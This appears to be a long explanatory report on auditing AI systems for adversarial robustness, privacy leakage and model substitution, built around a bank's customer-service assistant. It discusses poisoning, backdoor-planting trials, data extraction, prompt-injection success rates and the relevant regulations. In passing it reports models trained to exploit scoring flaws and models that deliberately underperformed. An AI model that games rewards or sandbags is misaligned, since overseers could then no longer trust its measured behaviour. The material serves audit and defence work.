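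The checks might catch 38 of the crude letters and 3 of the ordinary-looking ones. The overall catch rate would then be 68% (41/60), even though a careful attacker would usually get through. The auditor should therefore report results separately for each type and each route, along with how long the team took to respond.

The auditor keeps a list of every planted letter, and the bank removes them all before training the assistant that customers will use. To find out what the missed letters would have done, the bank can train a separate copy of the assistant on them and then delete that copy.

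A similar trial can test a scanner or a team of auditors. Someone prepares several copies of a model, plants a harmless backdoor in some of them and doesn't tell the testers which. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a trial in which three of four teams discovered that researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. In another trial, testers with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. An auditor who reports that a model seems clean should be able to say how often the same method has found a planted fault.

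### Measuring what a model leaks

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. To test the bank's assistant, the auditor could take 1,000 emails that the bank used for fine-tuning and 1,000 similar ones that it left out. The attack gives each email a score, often based on how well the model predicts its text, and the auditor classifies emails that score above a threshold as training emails. The true positive rate is the share of training emails classified correctly, and the false positive rate is the share of the other emails wrongly classified as training emails.

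Leakage can be serious even when an attack's overall accuracy is low. An attack that identifies 50 of the 1,000 training emails with no mistakes, and guesses at random about the rest, would be right only about 51% of the time (1,025 of the 2,000 emails). But the attacker would know for certain that those 50 emails were in the training data. The auditor should therefore ask for the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1%. The training emails and the other emails also have to be alike. If the training emails all came from 2024 and the others from 2026, the attack might only be recognising dates.

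Training-data extraction goes further, because the attacker gets the model to write out the data itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that a simple repetitive prompt made early versions of ChatGPT reproduce long passages of their training data. Testers can count how many known passages a model reproduces word for word within a stated number of attempts. This misses near copies, so Bullwinkel and colleagues instead scored how similar in meaning each output was to the closest training example. But a similarity score can flag harmless outputs, since two polite complaints about a late payment may score highly without either revealing anything private.

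Planted records make extraction easier to measure. The auditor could add an email with an invented six-digit code to the training data for a test copy of the model, then rank all million possible codes by how likely the model is to write them. If the planted code ranked first, that would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

In model extraction, an attacker tries to copy a model by sending it queries and training another model on the answers. Testers measure how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs, and how many queries it took. The agreement rate needs a baseline because if the bank's model classifies 90% of emails as routine, a copy that calls every email routine will agree with it 90% of the time without having learned anything useful. The auditor can use the number of queries to judge whether the API limit would slow an attacker down.

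### Auditing a differential privacy claim

Some developers claim that differential privacy limits what their model leaks. They usually achieve differential privacy by capping each record's influence on training and adding random noise. They express the strength of the protection with two numbers, *ε* (epsilon) and *δ* (delta). A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by *ε* doesn't hold.

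Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains a certain record. For any event *A* that depends on the trained model, differential privacy requires that:

P(*A* with the record) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*A* without the record) + *δ*

Now let *A* be the event that a membership inference attack says "this record was in the training data". With the record, the probability of *A* is the true positive rate (TPR). Without it, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). So:

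TPR ≤ e^*ε* × FPR + *δ*

Rearranging gives a lower bound on *ε*:

*ε* ≥ ln((TPR − *δ*) / FPR)

Suppose a developer claims an *ε* of 1 with *δ* close to zero, and an attack has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%. The lower bound on *ε* is then ln(0.30/0.01), or about 3.4, which contradicts the claim. If *ε* were 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% could have a true positive rate of at most about 2.7%.

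The measured rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does this by using the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. Suppose the 30% and 1% came from 100 trials with the record and 100 without it. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 21% and the false positive rate as high as 5.4%, which reduces the bound to about 1.4. With 1,000 trials of each kind, the bound would be about 2.7. Both bounds contradict a claim of 1, but only the one from the larger test contradicts a claim of 2.

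A tester who tries many attacks or thresholds and reports only the highest bound needs wider margins of error, because one result may be high by chance. The auditor should also check which end of the range a tool reports. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a set of auditing tools, uses the upper end for its final "empirical epsilon". The upper end may be a sensible warning for a developer, but only the lower end can show that a privacy claim is false.

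In the classic version of this audit, each trial is a separate training run, so 1,000 trials of each kind would require 2,000 models. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a method that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many artificial records, called canaries, and includes each in the training data with a probability of one half. After training, the auditor uses an attack to guess which canaries were included. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) notes that this audit takes no more computation than training the model once. But the canaries all influence the same model, so their results aren't independent, and the auditor has to use a formula designed for one-run tests instead of the simple one above.

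### Why a failed attack does not prove privacy

Differential privacy limits the success of every possible attack, but an audit tries only a few. An attack that guesses by coin toss has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 50%, so with *δ* at zero the bound is ln 1 = 0, even if the model could output every customer's email. An auditor can therefore use a high bound to refute a privacy claim, but can't take a low one as confirmation, because the attack may have been weak.

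Good attacks can also produce lower bounds far below the guaranteed *ε*. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited image classifiers trained with an *ε* of 10. In one comparison, the average lower bounds were only 0.72 and 0.98, and they varied widely between runs. For classifiers trained with an *ε* of 1, the bounds were close to zero. An auditor who saw only a bound of 0.98 might have believed a claim that *ε* was 1, although the training guaranteed only that it was at most 10.

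One-run tests may be unable to close this gap. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that these tests give valid lower bounds, but for some training methods the bounds seem to stay below the true value no matter how much data the tester collects.

The number of trials also limits how high a lower bound on *ε* an audit can establish, as *UniAud* (2025) points out. With 100 trials of each kind, even an attack that made no mistakes could show only that *ε* is at least about 3.3, at 95% confidence. That test could not disprove a claimed *ε* of 8, so the auditor should calculate the highest bound the test could establish before running it.

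To support a privacy claim, the auditor needs both the mathematical proof and evidence that the developer's software does what the proof assumes. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* warns that mistakes in either the analysis or the software can make the claimed limit wrong. The auditor should check how much noise the software adds, how it caps each record's influence, and how many training steps it ran. A test with canaries is a useful second check because it may expose mistakes that a code review missed.

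The auditor should also check whether the claim covers each email or each customer. If the bank promises an *ε* of 1 for each email, a customer who sent ten emails may be protected only at an *ε* of 10. At that level, the formula allows an attack with a false positive rate of 1% to have a true positive rate of 100%. To protect customers, the bank should make the claim for everything one customer wrote, and the auditor should test it by adding and removing all of a customer's emails together.

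## How much access does an auditor need, and is the audited system the one in use?

The bank's supplier refused to show the auditor how it had trained the original model, so the audit report gave no opinion on that training. Even an auditor with full access can judge only the version they see, which may not be the one customers are using.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with black-box access, who can only send queries and read the outputs, will miss serious problems. It describes two intermediate levels between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access gives the auditor some internal information. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any test on the model's internals but cannot copy the weights.

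| Access | What the auditor can do | Use in the audit of the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search for attacks automatically, try attacks that worked on other models | Count how many malicious emails produce a refund |
| Grey-box | All of the above, plus use partial information such as the probability of each word | See how close a failed attack came to working |
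| De facto white-box | All of the above, plus calculate gradients, study or alter the model's internal activity, and fine-tune it | Run a backdoor scanner on the supplier's servers |
| White-box | All of the above, plus copy the weights | Run the scanner on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, documents, training data and earlier test results | Trace where the training emails came from |

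Gradients make the search for attacks more efficient, and they can matter even when the real attacker has no access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-source model and then trying them on the closed ones.

A black-box tester also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. In the bank's test, the auditor needed internal records to see how often attacks succeeded after getting past the filter.

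With white-box access, testers can also change the model's internal activity directly instead of looking for an input that has the same effect. Casper and colleagues think a model that withstands such "latent space attacks" gives stronger assurance, though research on them is still developing. An outsider who can reach the system only by email cannot change its internal activity, so the auditor should not count these attacks in the success rate for outsiders.

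*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because queries are easy to repeat, test how the system actually behaves, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models, including manually written prompts, are competitive with white-box ones.

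The two papers are compatible if the access an auditor needs depends on the requirement being checked. A skilled team with only an email account can show that the assistant pays out refunds it shouldn't. But the team cannot check for poisoned training data, and an attacker could hide a backdoor that no feasible number of queries would reveal. An auditor with all the documents but no way to query the assistant could examine records of the training data but could not test whether the assistant pays out improper refunds.

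### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers worry that an auditor, or someone who hacks the auditor, could steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards. Code and documents contain trade secrets, and training data may contain personal data, such as the bank's old customer emails. Casper and colleagues add that developers may fear an auditor would find evidence of weak performance or careless risk management, which could damage their reputation or make them legally liable.

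One solution is a restricted interface that lets the auditor run white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface is hard to design because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from other information, such as the products of the weights and their inputs. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

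In another version, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data, uses them to write tests, and submits the tests to run on the real model and data. The bank's auditor could write a leakage test using invented emails, without reading real customers' emails. But the auditor would need a way to confirm that the bank ran the test on the right model and returned all the results.

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's premises, which gives them more freedom than an interface but requires them to travel. Casper and colleagues point to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities.

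Contracts can also impose confidentiality duties and conflict-of-interest rules, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that such rules, if enforced, could make auditors about as safe as the developer's own employees, who may take knowledge with them to a competitor. The comparison is fair for one person, but auditors add to the number of people with access, and someone who audits several developers could carry ideas between them.

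When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and limited documents. In 2026, even government institutes still depended mostly on developers' voluntary cooperation. Unless the law requires more, an auditor gets the access the developer agrees to. An audit report should therefore state what access the auditor had, because readers cannot otherwise tell what "no problems found" means.

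Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, described on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, discussed ways to check a system without unrestricted access to its weights or infrastructure. Two of these, confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs, could also help show which model is in use.

### How an audit can examine the wrong system

The audited system may differ from the one in use for innocent reasons. For example, an engineer might install version 3.3 of a bank's assistant the day after the auditor finishes testing version 3.2. But a company could also give the auditor a copy with a stricter filter than the one in use, or switch to a cheaper model after the audit.

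*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling customers. It could use a smaller model when demand is high, skip some of the model's layers, ignore earlier parts of a long conversation, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. It could also quantize the model, storing its weights with less precision. An attack that failed against the full model might succeed against the quantized one, so the attack success rate an auditor measured on the full model may not apply.

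A company can also tune its system to a test it knows. The auditor can look for this by keeping some of the malicious emails secret. If 1% of the known emails get past the filter but 9% of equally difficult secret ones do, the bank has probably tuned the filter to the known ones, intentionally or not.

### Hashes

The simplest safeguard is to record a hash of every file that affects the assistant's behaviour. These include the weights, the system prompt, the email filter and the list of tools with their permissions. The auditor can then:

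1. calculate the hashes before the test and keep a signed list of them
2. confirm that the test system uses those files
3. recalculate the hashes on the live servers, without announcing the date
4. compare any difference with the bank's record of changes

If the hashes differ, the auditor has to find out what changed. A difference isn't proof of cheating, since correcting one letter in the system prompt would change the hash. Matching hashes show that the right files are on the server, but the server might be running a model from another folder or sending some requests to another company.

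### Unannounced queries

To test what customers receive, the auditor can open an ordinary account without telling the provider, send questions, and compare the answers with those of the audited version. The account and questions should look like a normal customer's, because a provider that recognises the auditor could send those requests to the audited model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

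In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) evaluated tests for detecting whether a provider has substituted another model for the one it advertises, including statistical comparisons of outputs and benchmark scores. They considered providers that quantize the model, switch models at random or try to evade benchmarks. Random switching makes detection harder because most answers still come from the advertised model.

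Suppose 10% of answers come from another model. If the auditor could recognise every substituted answer, 30 queries would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one. If only one in five substituted answers looked unusual enough to recognise, the auditor would need about 150 queries for a similar chance.

Honest providers also change their outputs, for example by adjusting how randomly the model chooses words or by adding a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test based on how these changes differ from partial substitution. A change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most of them unchanged and adds a few that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The company reports that its test can detect a low rate of substitution with few queries, while Song says that substitution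 at low rates is undetectable from the visible text alone. Until independent testers settle this, a clean result is weak evidence that no substitution took place.

### Hardware attestation

Some chips can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which even the computer's operator should be unable to alter a program unnoticed. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a hash of it. The auditor sends a new random number, and the hardware signs a statement containing the hash and that number, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. The auditor then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the audited program.

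The program must also check the hash of the weights. Otherwise the operator could run the approved program with a different model, and the attestation would still be valid.

The model runs only once, so attestation should take much less computation than the cryptographic proofs described below. But the operator needs suitable hardware, and Cai and colleagues warn of trade-offs between security, performance and providers' willingness to adopt it. Song notes that attestation depends on particular graphics processors (GPUs) and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and trust that the chip resists attacks that extract secrets from physical traces such as timing.

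### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a stated model produced an output without relying on a chip manufacturer:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights that ties the company to them.
2. The auditor confirms that the commitment belongs to the model they tested.
3. The company runs the model on a prompt and builds a proof from the record of the calculation.
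4. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the output and the proof can check that they fit together, without seeing the weights.

The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights or the calculation.

These proofs now take much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token.

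| System | Model | Time to build a proof | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Slow for a small model |
| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, at a cost of about 6.4 cents | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, when one GPU proves 24 requests together | By default, checks only one output token per proof |
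| Song's FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one response | Checks only a sample of the calculation |

The proving times are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things on different hardware. Proving also still takes much longer than running the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary deployment takes to process the prompt.

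Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends them for models whose weights are already public. Sable proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different runs. In one test, this version and the original agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Because an attack might work on one version and not the other, the company would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and the auditor would have to attack that version.

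Song's system is meant to work with the model as companies normally run it. To save time, it checks random samples of the calculation. At the default tolerance of 50%, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation on every response and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, so its claims need outside checking.

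An auditor may not need a proof for every answer. If the bank ran a model like Solberg's and its customers sent 50,000 emails of 4,096 tokens each, proving all the replies would cost about $3,200 and occupy one GPU for 54 days. The auditor could instead choose 300 replies at random after customers had received them, and the bank could prove only those for about $19. If 1% of all replies came from another model, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The bank should be unable to produce a valid proof for that reply.

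Even a perfect proof covers only the model, so it would not have revealed the timer in the payment software. If the audited model has a backdoor, the bank can still produce a valid proof that that model wrote the reply.

### When does an audit's conclusion expire?

Changes to the system can make an old test result misleading. Retraining might remove a defence or bring in poisoned emails. A new system prompt might weaken an instruction that had stopped an attack, and a new tool can make a successful attack far more harmful. Owotogbe and colleagues note that changes in a system's input data or operating conditions can also make earlier evidence less representative.

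An audit's conclusion can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. Kurakin and colleagues found that a model that withstands a weaker attacking model may fail against a stronger one. An auditor who had tested it only with the weaker attacker would need to revise the conclusion as soon as criminals could use the stronger one.

In EN 304 223, ETSI attaches different duties to different events:

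| Event | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a system | Test its security (5.2.5-1) | Treat a major update as a new version and test again (5.4.1-2) |
| A company plans to use a released model | Re-run evaluations (5.2.3-3) | |
| Someone adds or changes a setting | Review the threats and risks (5.1.3-1.1) | Log changes to system prompts and other settings (5.2.4-3) |
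| A developer revises a model after user feedback or continuous learning | Repeat the checks and cleaning of data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | |
| New AI threats emerge | Update staff training (5.1.1-1) | Review the threat model regularly (5.1.3-1) |
| The system's behaviour changes over time | Keep logs (5.4.2-1) | Analyse the logs and monitor performance (5.4.2-2 and 5.4.2-4) |

No provision expressly requires a new test when somebody publishes a new attack. An auditor could argue that the general duty to analyse threats and manage risks requires one, but the bank might reply that it had met that duty by updating its staff training and reviewing its threat model. The heading on "life cycle triggers" in the draft of prEN 18282 does not show which events count as triggers.

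The audit contract can fill this gap. For example, the bank could agree to retest after any change to the model, prompt, filter or tools, within 30 days after someone publishes an attack that works on similar assistants, and at least once a year. A retest can cover only what the change or new attack affects. If the bank raises the refund limit, the auditor needs to run new attacks on the refund process but doesn't need to trace the training data again.

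### Continuous auditing

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how to automate repeated checks and assigns three roles. The auditee, usually the provider, defines the scope and runs the measurements. The auditing party assesses the results, and a third role issues the statement of conformity. In a self-assessment, the provider fills all three roles. In a third-party assessment, an outside body judges the evidence, and that body must be accredited if the assessment is for certification.

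Before the automated checks can start, the provider turns broad requirements into something a program can measure. ETSI illustrates this with an invented assistant that summarises customer support tickets and might reveal personal data:

1. The provider collects the requirements that apply, in this case from the AI Act and EU data protection law.
2. It identifies the qualities at stake, here privacy and accountability, and the risks to them.
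3. It writes a specific requirement that no readable personal data may appear in answers or logs.
4. It chooses a metric and a threshold. A scanner may find personal data in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries.
5. It sets up the measurement, which looks for names, email addresses and phone numbers every week and whenever the provider deploys a new version.

The measurement cycle begins on a schedule or after an update or a warning, such as a security anomaly. Software collects the evidence, compares the results with the thresholds, and produces a report. If the results meet the thresholds, the system receives or keeps its conformity status. If they don't, the responsible party must adjust or revoke the status, and the next cycle is used to check whether the provider's repair worked.

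In the example, the scanner finds personal data in 0.3% of outputs and log entries. This is within the limit, so the assistant passes, even though the written requirement allowed no personal data. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. But scanners also miss personal data. If this one found only half of the affected outputs and entries and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.6%, which is above the limit.

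ETSI's other example is a program that forecasts sales. The measured difference between its recent data and its training data reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the program temporarily loses its conformity status and the provider plans to retrain it on recent data. Retraining may be sensible for sales forecasts, but if the data changed because someone was poisoning a spam filter, for example, retraining the filter on recent emails would complete the attack.

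The provider also chooses the metrics and thresholds and supplies the evidence. ETSI requires the provider to justify each threshold based on the system's use and risks, and where applicable, an outside auditor must verify or formally accept the choices. This review is essential because an automated program would apply a threshold even if it were too lenient.

A certification body with a secure connection to the provider's evidence could maintain what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which software renews or revokes as results arrive. This would shorten the time between a failure and its discovery. But the provider controls the systems that produce the evidence, so the certification body would still need hashes, attestation or surprise inspections to confirm that the evidence came from the live system.

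### Which controls can software check?

Software is good at comparing records and repeating known tests. It is much less useful for deciding whether they are still the right tests.

| Control | What software can measure | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Whether hashes on the live servers match the audited ones | Whether a change needs a new test |
| Permissions | Whether the assistant has a permission that is not on the approved list | Whether it needs each permission on the list |
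| API rate limits | Whether the limit works | Whether the limit would slow a realistic attacker |
| Resistance to prompt injection | The success rate of a fixed attack set or an automated attacker | Whether a skilled person could find something better |
| Protection against poisoning | Unrecorded changes to data, and known suspicious patterns | Whether the sources deserve trust |
| Protection against backdoors | The result of a scanner | Which kinds of backdoor the scanner could have missed |
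| Protection against data leakage | How often known or planted records appear in outputs | Whether the attacks were strong enough |
| Human approval of refunds | Whether each refund has an approval, and how long it took | Whether the employee understood what they approved |

Automated attackers, such as the groups of AI agents that Kurakin and colleagues built, can do some of the work that once needed a person. The bank could run one after every update. But someone still has to give it new methods and check that its successes are real.

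The bank's most useful automatic check would probably be the simplest, a program that compares every refund above €100 with the approval records. It could have exposed the timer on the first weekend the timer paid a refund without approval. It could also have flagged the employee who approved 40 refunds in two minutes.

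## What can policymakers require, and how can they check an audit?

The bank hired its auditor voluntarily. As of December 2026, none of the laws described below requires a company to have an outsider audit its defences against adversarial attacks. Some will from 2027 or 2028, but several cover such attacks only as part of a wider duty to manage AI risks.

| Law or policy | Does it cover AML defences? | Does it require an outside audit? | When does it apply? |
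|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, in Article 15(5) | For some systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Partly: developers must test them with attacks | No, but the Commission can evaluate them | Already applies |
| Illinois SB 315, on large developers of advanced models | Only within wider safety duties | Yes, every year | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
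| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on similar developers | Only within wider safety duties | No | From January 2026 and January 2027 |
| White House accord | Only within wider safety commitments | It includes an external auditor but is voluntary | Since September 2026 |
| UK code of practice on AI cybersecurity | Yes | No, and the code is voluntary | Since January 2025 |

### Duties and powers in the European Union

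In the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including resistance to poisoning and evasion. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as lifts and medical devices. The Parliament and Council cited late standards as one reason for the delay.

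A system put on the market before its deadline has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a company starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 and never redesigns it. If applicants learn in 2029 to fool the software with hidden text, the Act will not require the company to make it resist the attack. For systems intended for use by public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

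National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, will enforce most of these rules. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers to give them full access, remotely if appropriate, to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. It lets an authority see the source code only if the authority needs the code to assess conformity and has already found that checks based on the data and documents were not enough.

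An authority would need a model's weights to run a backdoor scanner like Microsoft's. Article 74 does not mention weights, so a provider might dispute a request for them.

Authorities can also test a system themselves. The EU's general market surveillance rules let them obtain a product under a cover identity, inspect it and reverse-engineer it, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. A regulator could therefore open an ordinary customer account and attack the same system customers use.

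The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff. The office can also appoint outside auditors to help, order a company to give access to its AI system, and recover its own costs when it finds a breach. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an average daily turnover of €10 million, that would be up to €500,000 a day.

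The European Commission's strongest powers of access are over general-purpose models themselves. Under its *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Evaluators can ask for the weights, the servers that run the model and anything else that the developer's own employees can reach. They can also make the developer switch off logging of their activity, so that the developer cannot learn their attacks and prepare for them next time.

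When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These powers give evaluators much more access than most private auditors get, but a test of the supplier's model would not show whether the bank's assistant can be tricked into paying refunds.

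A provider that breaks its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act* puts the maximum fine for supplying incorrect or misleading information at €7.5 million or 1%. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for breaking its duties as a provider. The July amendment extended this rule to companies slightly above that size.

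### Duties in the United States and the United Kingdom

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (Cooley, 2026). It would not cover a bank that only fine-tunes a smaller model.

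Each of these developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance.

The Act mainly concerns catastrophic risks. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must write, publish and update a framework covering these risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, among other subjects. The summary does not mention AML defences. A developer could promise in its framework to test for backdoors before each release, which an auditor could check much more easily than a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

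According to the technology supplier Carahsoft's summary of the rules, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. State officials also receive the report. Officials should check that the redaction has not removed the threat model or the limits of the tests.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of revenue. In the EU, a company with €500 million in revenue could be fined €15 million, or 3%. A large developer may therefore worry less about the Illinois penalty than about the publicity.

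Unlike Illinois's law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require an independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The three laws are otherwise very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026). All require developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

In 2025, a California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety measures. Another California bill that year, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would also accept complaints about them. Both bills concern AI in general rather than AML defences. Officials should check the legislature's records to see whether either bill became law before relying on it.

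The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor, but a company that signed it and hired none would not break the law merely by breaking that promise. It might break the law if it falsely told customers that the audit had taken place. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat false claims about a model's robustness as deceptive. They were less sure that the FTC could act against a company that made no claims but had weak security.

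The UK also relies mainly on voluntary measures. Its code of practice, which ETSI developed into EN 304 223, covers AML defences directly, but companies don't have to follow it.

### The missing audit protocols

A law can require companies to hire auditors, but it does not give those auditors a reliable method. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reports that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to check whether anyone follows AI security standards. Many attacks specific to AI have no reliable testing tools yet.

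The researchers held a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems averaged 36.83, the eighth-highest score. They are seventh in the published list because the researchers merged two higher-scoring proposals on sharing information.

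Audit protocols did better on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated as:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Seven other experts estimated the effort, including difficulty, coordination and money. Audit protocols scored 1.74, second only to a public collection of security resources, at 2.29. Audit protocols are missing from the published list of the ten most cost-effective projects because they were already on the importance list.

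The importance ranking is fragile. If one expert had rated audit protocols 4 instead of 5, the average would have fallen by at least 6.4 points (90/14), enough to drop the project out of the top ten. It would still have come second for cost-effectiveness, but the cost-effectiveness score depends on how many existing efforts the researchers found, and they could count only public ones.

Gekker and colleagues propose seven projects:

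- government-led red teaming of leading AI companies, using intelligence about real attackers
- "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together and share findings during the test
- continuous checks between periodic audits
- standard audit procedures, with interview guides, sampling methods and report templates
- software that automates part of the assessment
- rules on auditors' qualifications, independence and quality
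- studies of whether audits find real weaknesses, whether different auditors agree, and whether companies with good results have fewer incidents

For a policymaker, the studies deserve early funding, because a detailed procedure could make auditors consistent without making them any better at finding weaknesses.

Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and auditing to AI developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded it and own shares. The paper discloses that its recommendation on audit protocols could expand Irregular's market, and that the company's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND, a research organisation that employed several authors, asked independent reviewers to look for bias. This offers some protection, but the review came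 after Irregular had helped design the study. The paper's central complaint doesn't rely on Irregular's evidence alone, because Berghoff and colleagues had already made it in 2021.

### Six ways to check the auditors

A clean audit report could mean that the system is secure or that the auditor was weak. A government can find out which in several ways, and the table roughly compares their costs.

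| Tool | What it can detect | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a sample of audits | Auditors who miss weaknesses or accept poor evidence | High for each audit | Competent auditors can disagree |
| Public test facilities | Weak defences, and auditors who miss planted faults | High, mostly for staff, computers and security | Developers may prepare for the tests |
| Standard report format | Missing threat models, versions and limits | Low | Auditors may fill in the form without testing well |
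| Register of auditors | Conflicts of interest, and auditors who never fail anyone | Low, but higher if officials check the entries | Customers may take registration as approval |
| Incident reporting | Attacks that succeeded after a clean audit | Moderate, for companies' monitoring and officials' time | Companies may miss or hide attacks |
| Liability for false statements | Lies that come out in an investigation | High for each case | Companies may make vaguer claims |

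The most direct way to check an audit is to repeat it. Suppose a firm carried out 40 audits and did ten badly. A regulator that repeated five at random would have about a 78% chance of including at least one bad audit. If each repeat cost €80,000, the regulator would spend €400,000 instead of the €3.2 million needed to repeat them all. Gekker and colleagues want governments to have the authority to make such spot checks.

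The second team has to examine the same version of the system, so the company would need to keep a copy. If the second team finds a weakness that the first auditor missed, the first auditor was not necessarily careless. The second team may have been lucky, or used an attack method that nobody knew about a year earlier. The regulator should therefore ask whether a competent auditor could have found the weakness at the time.

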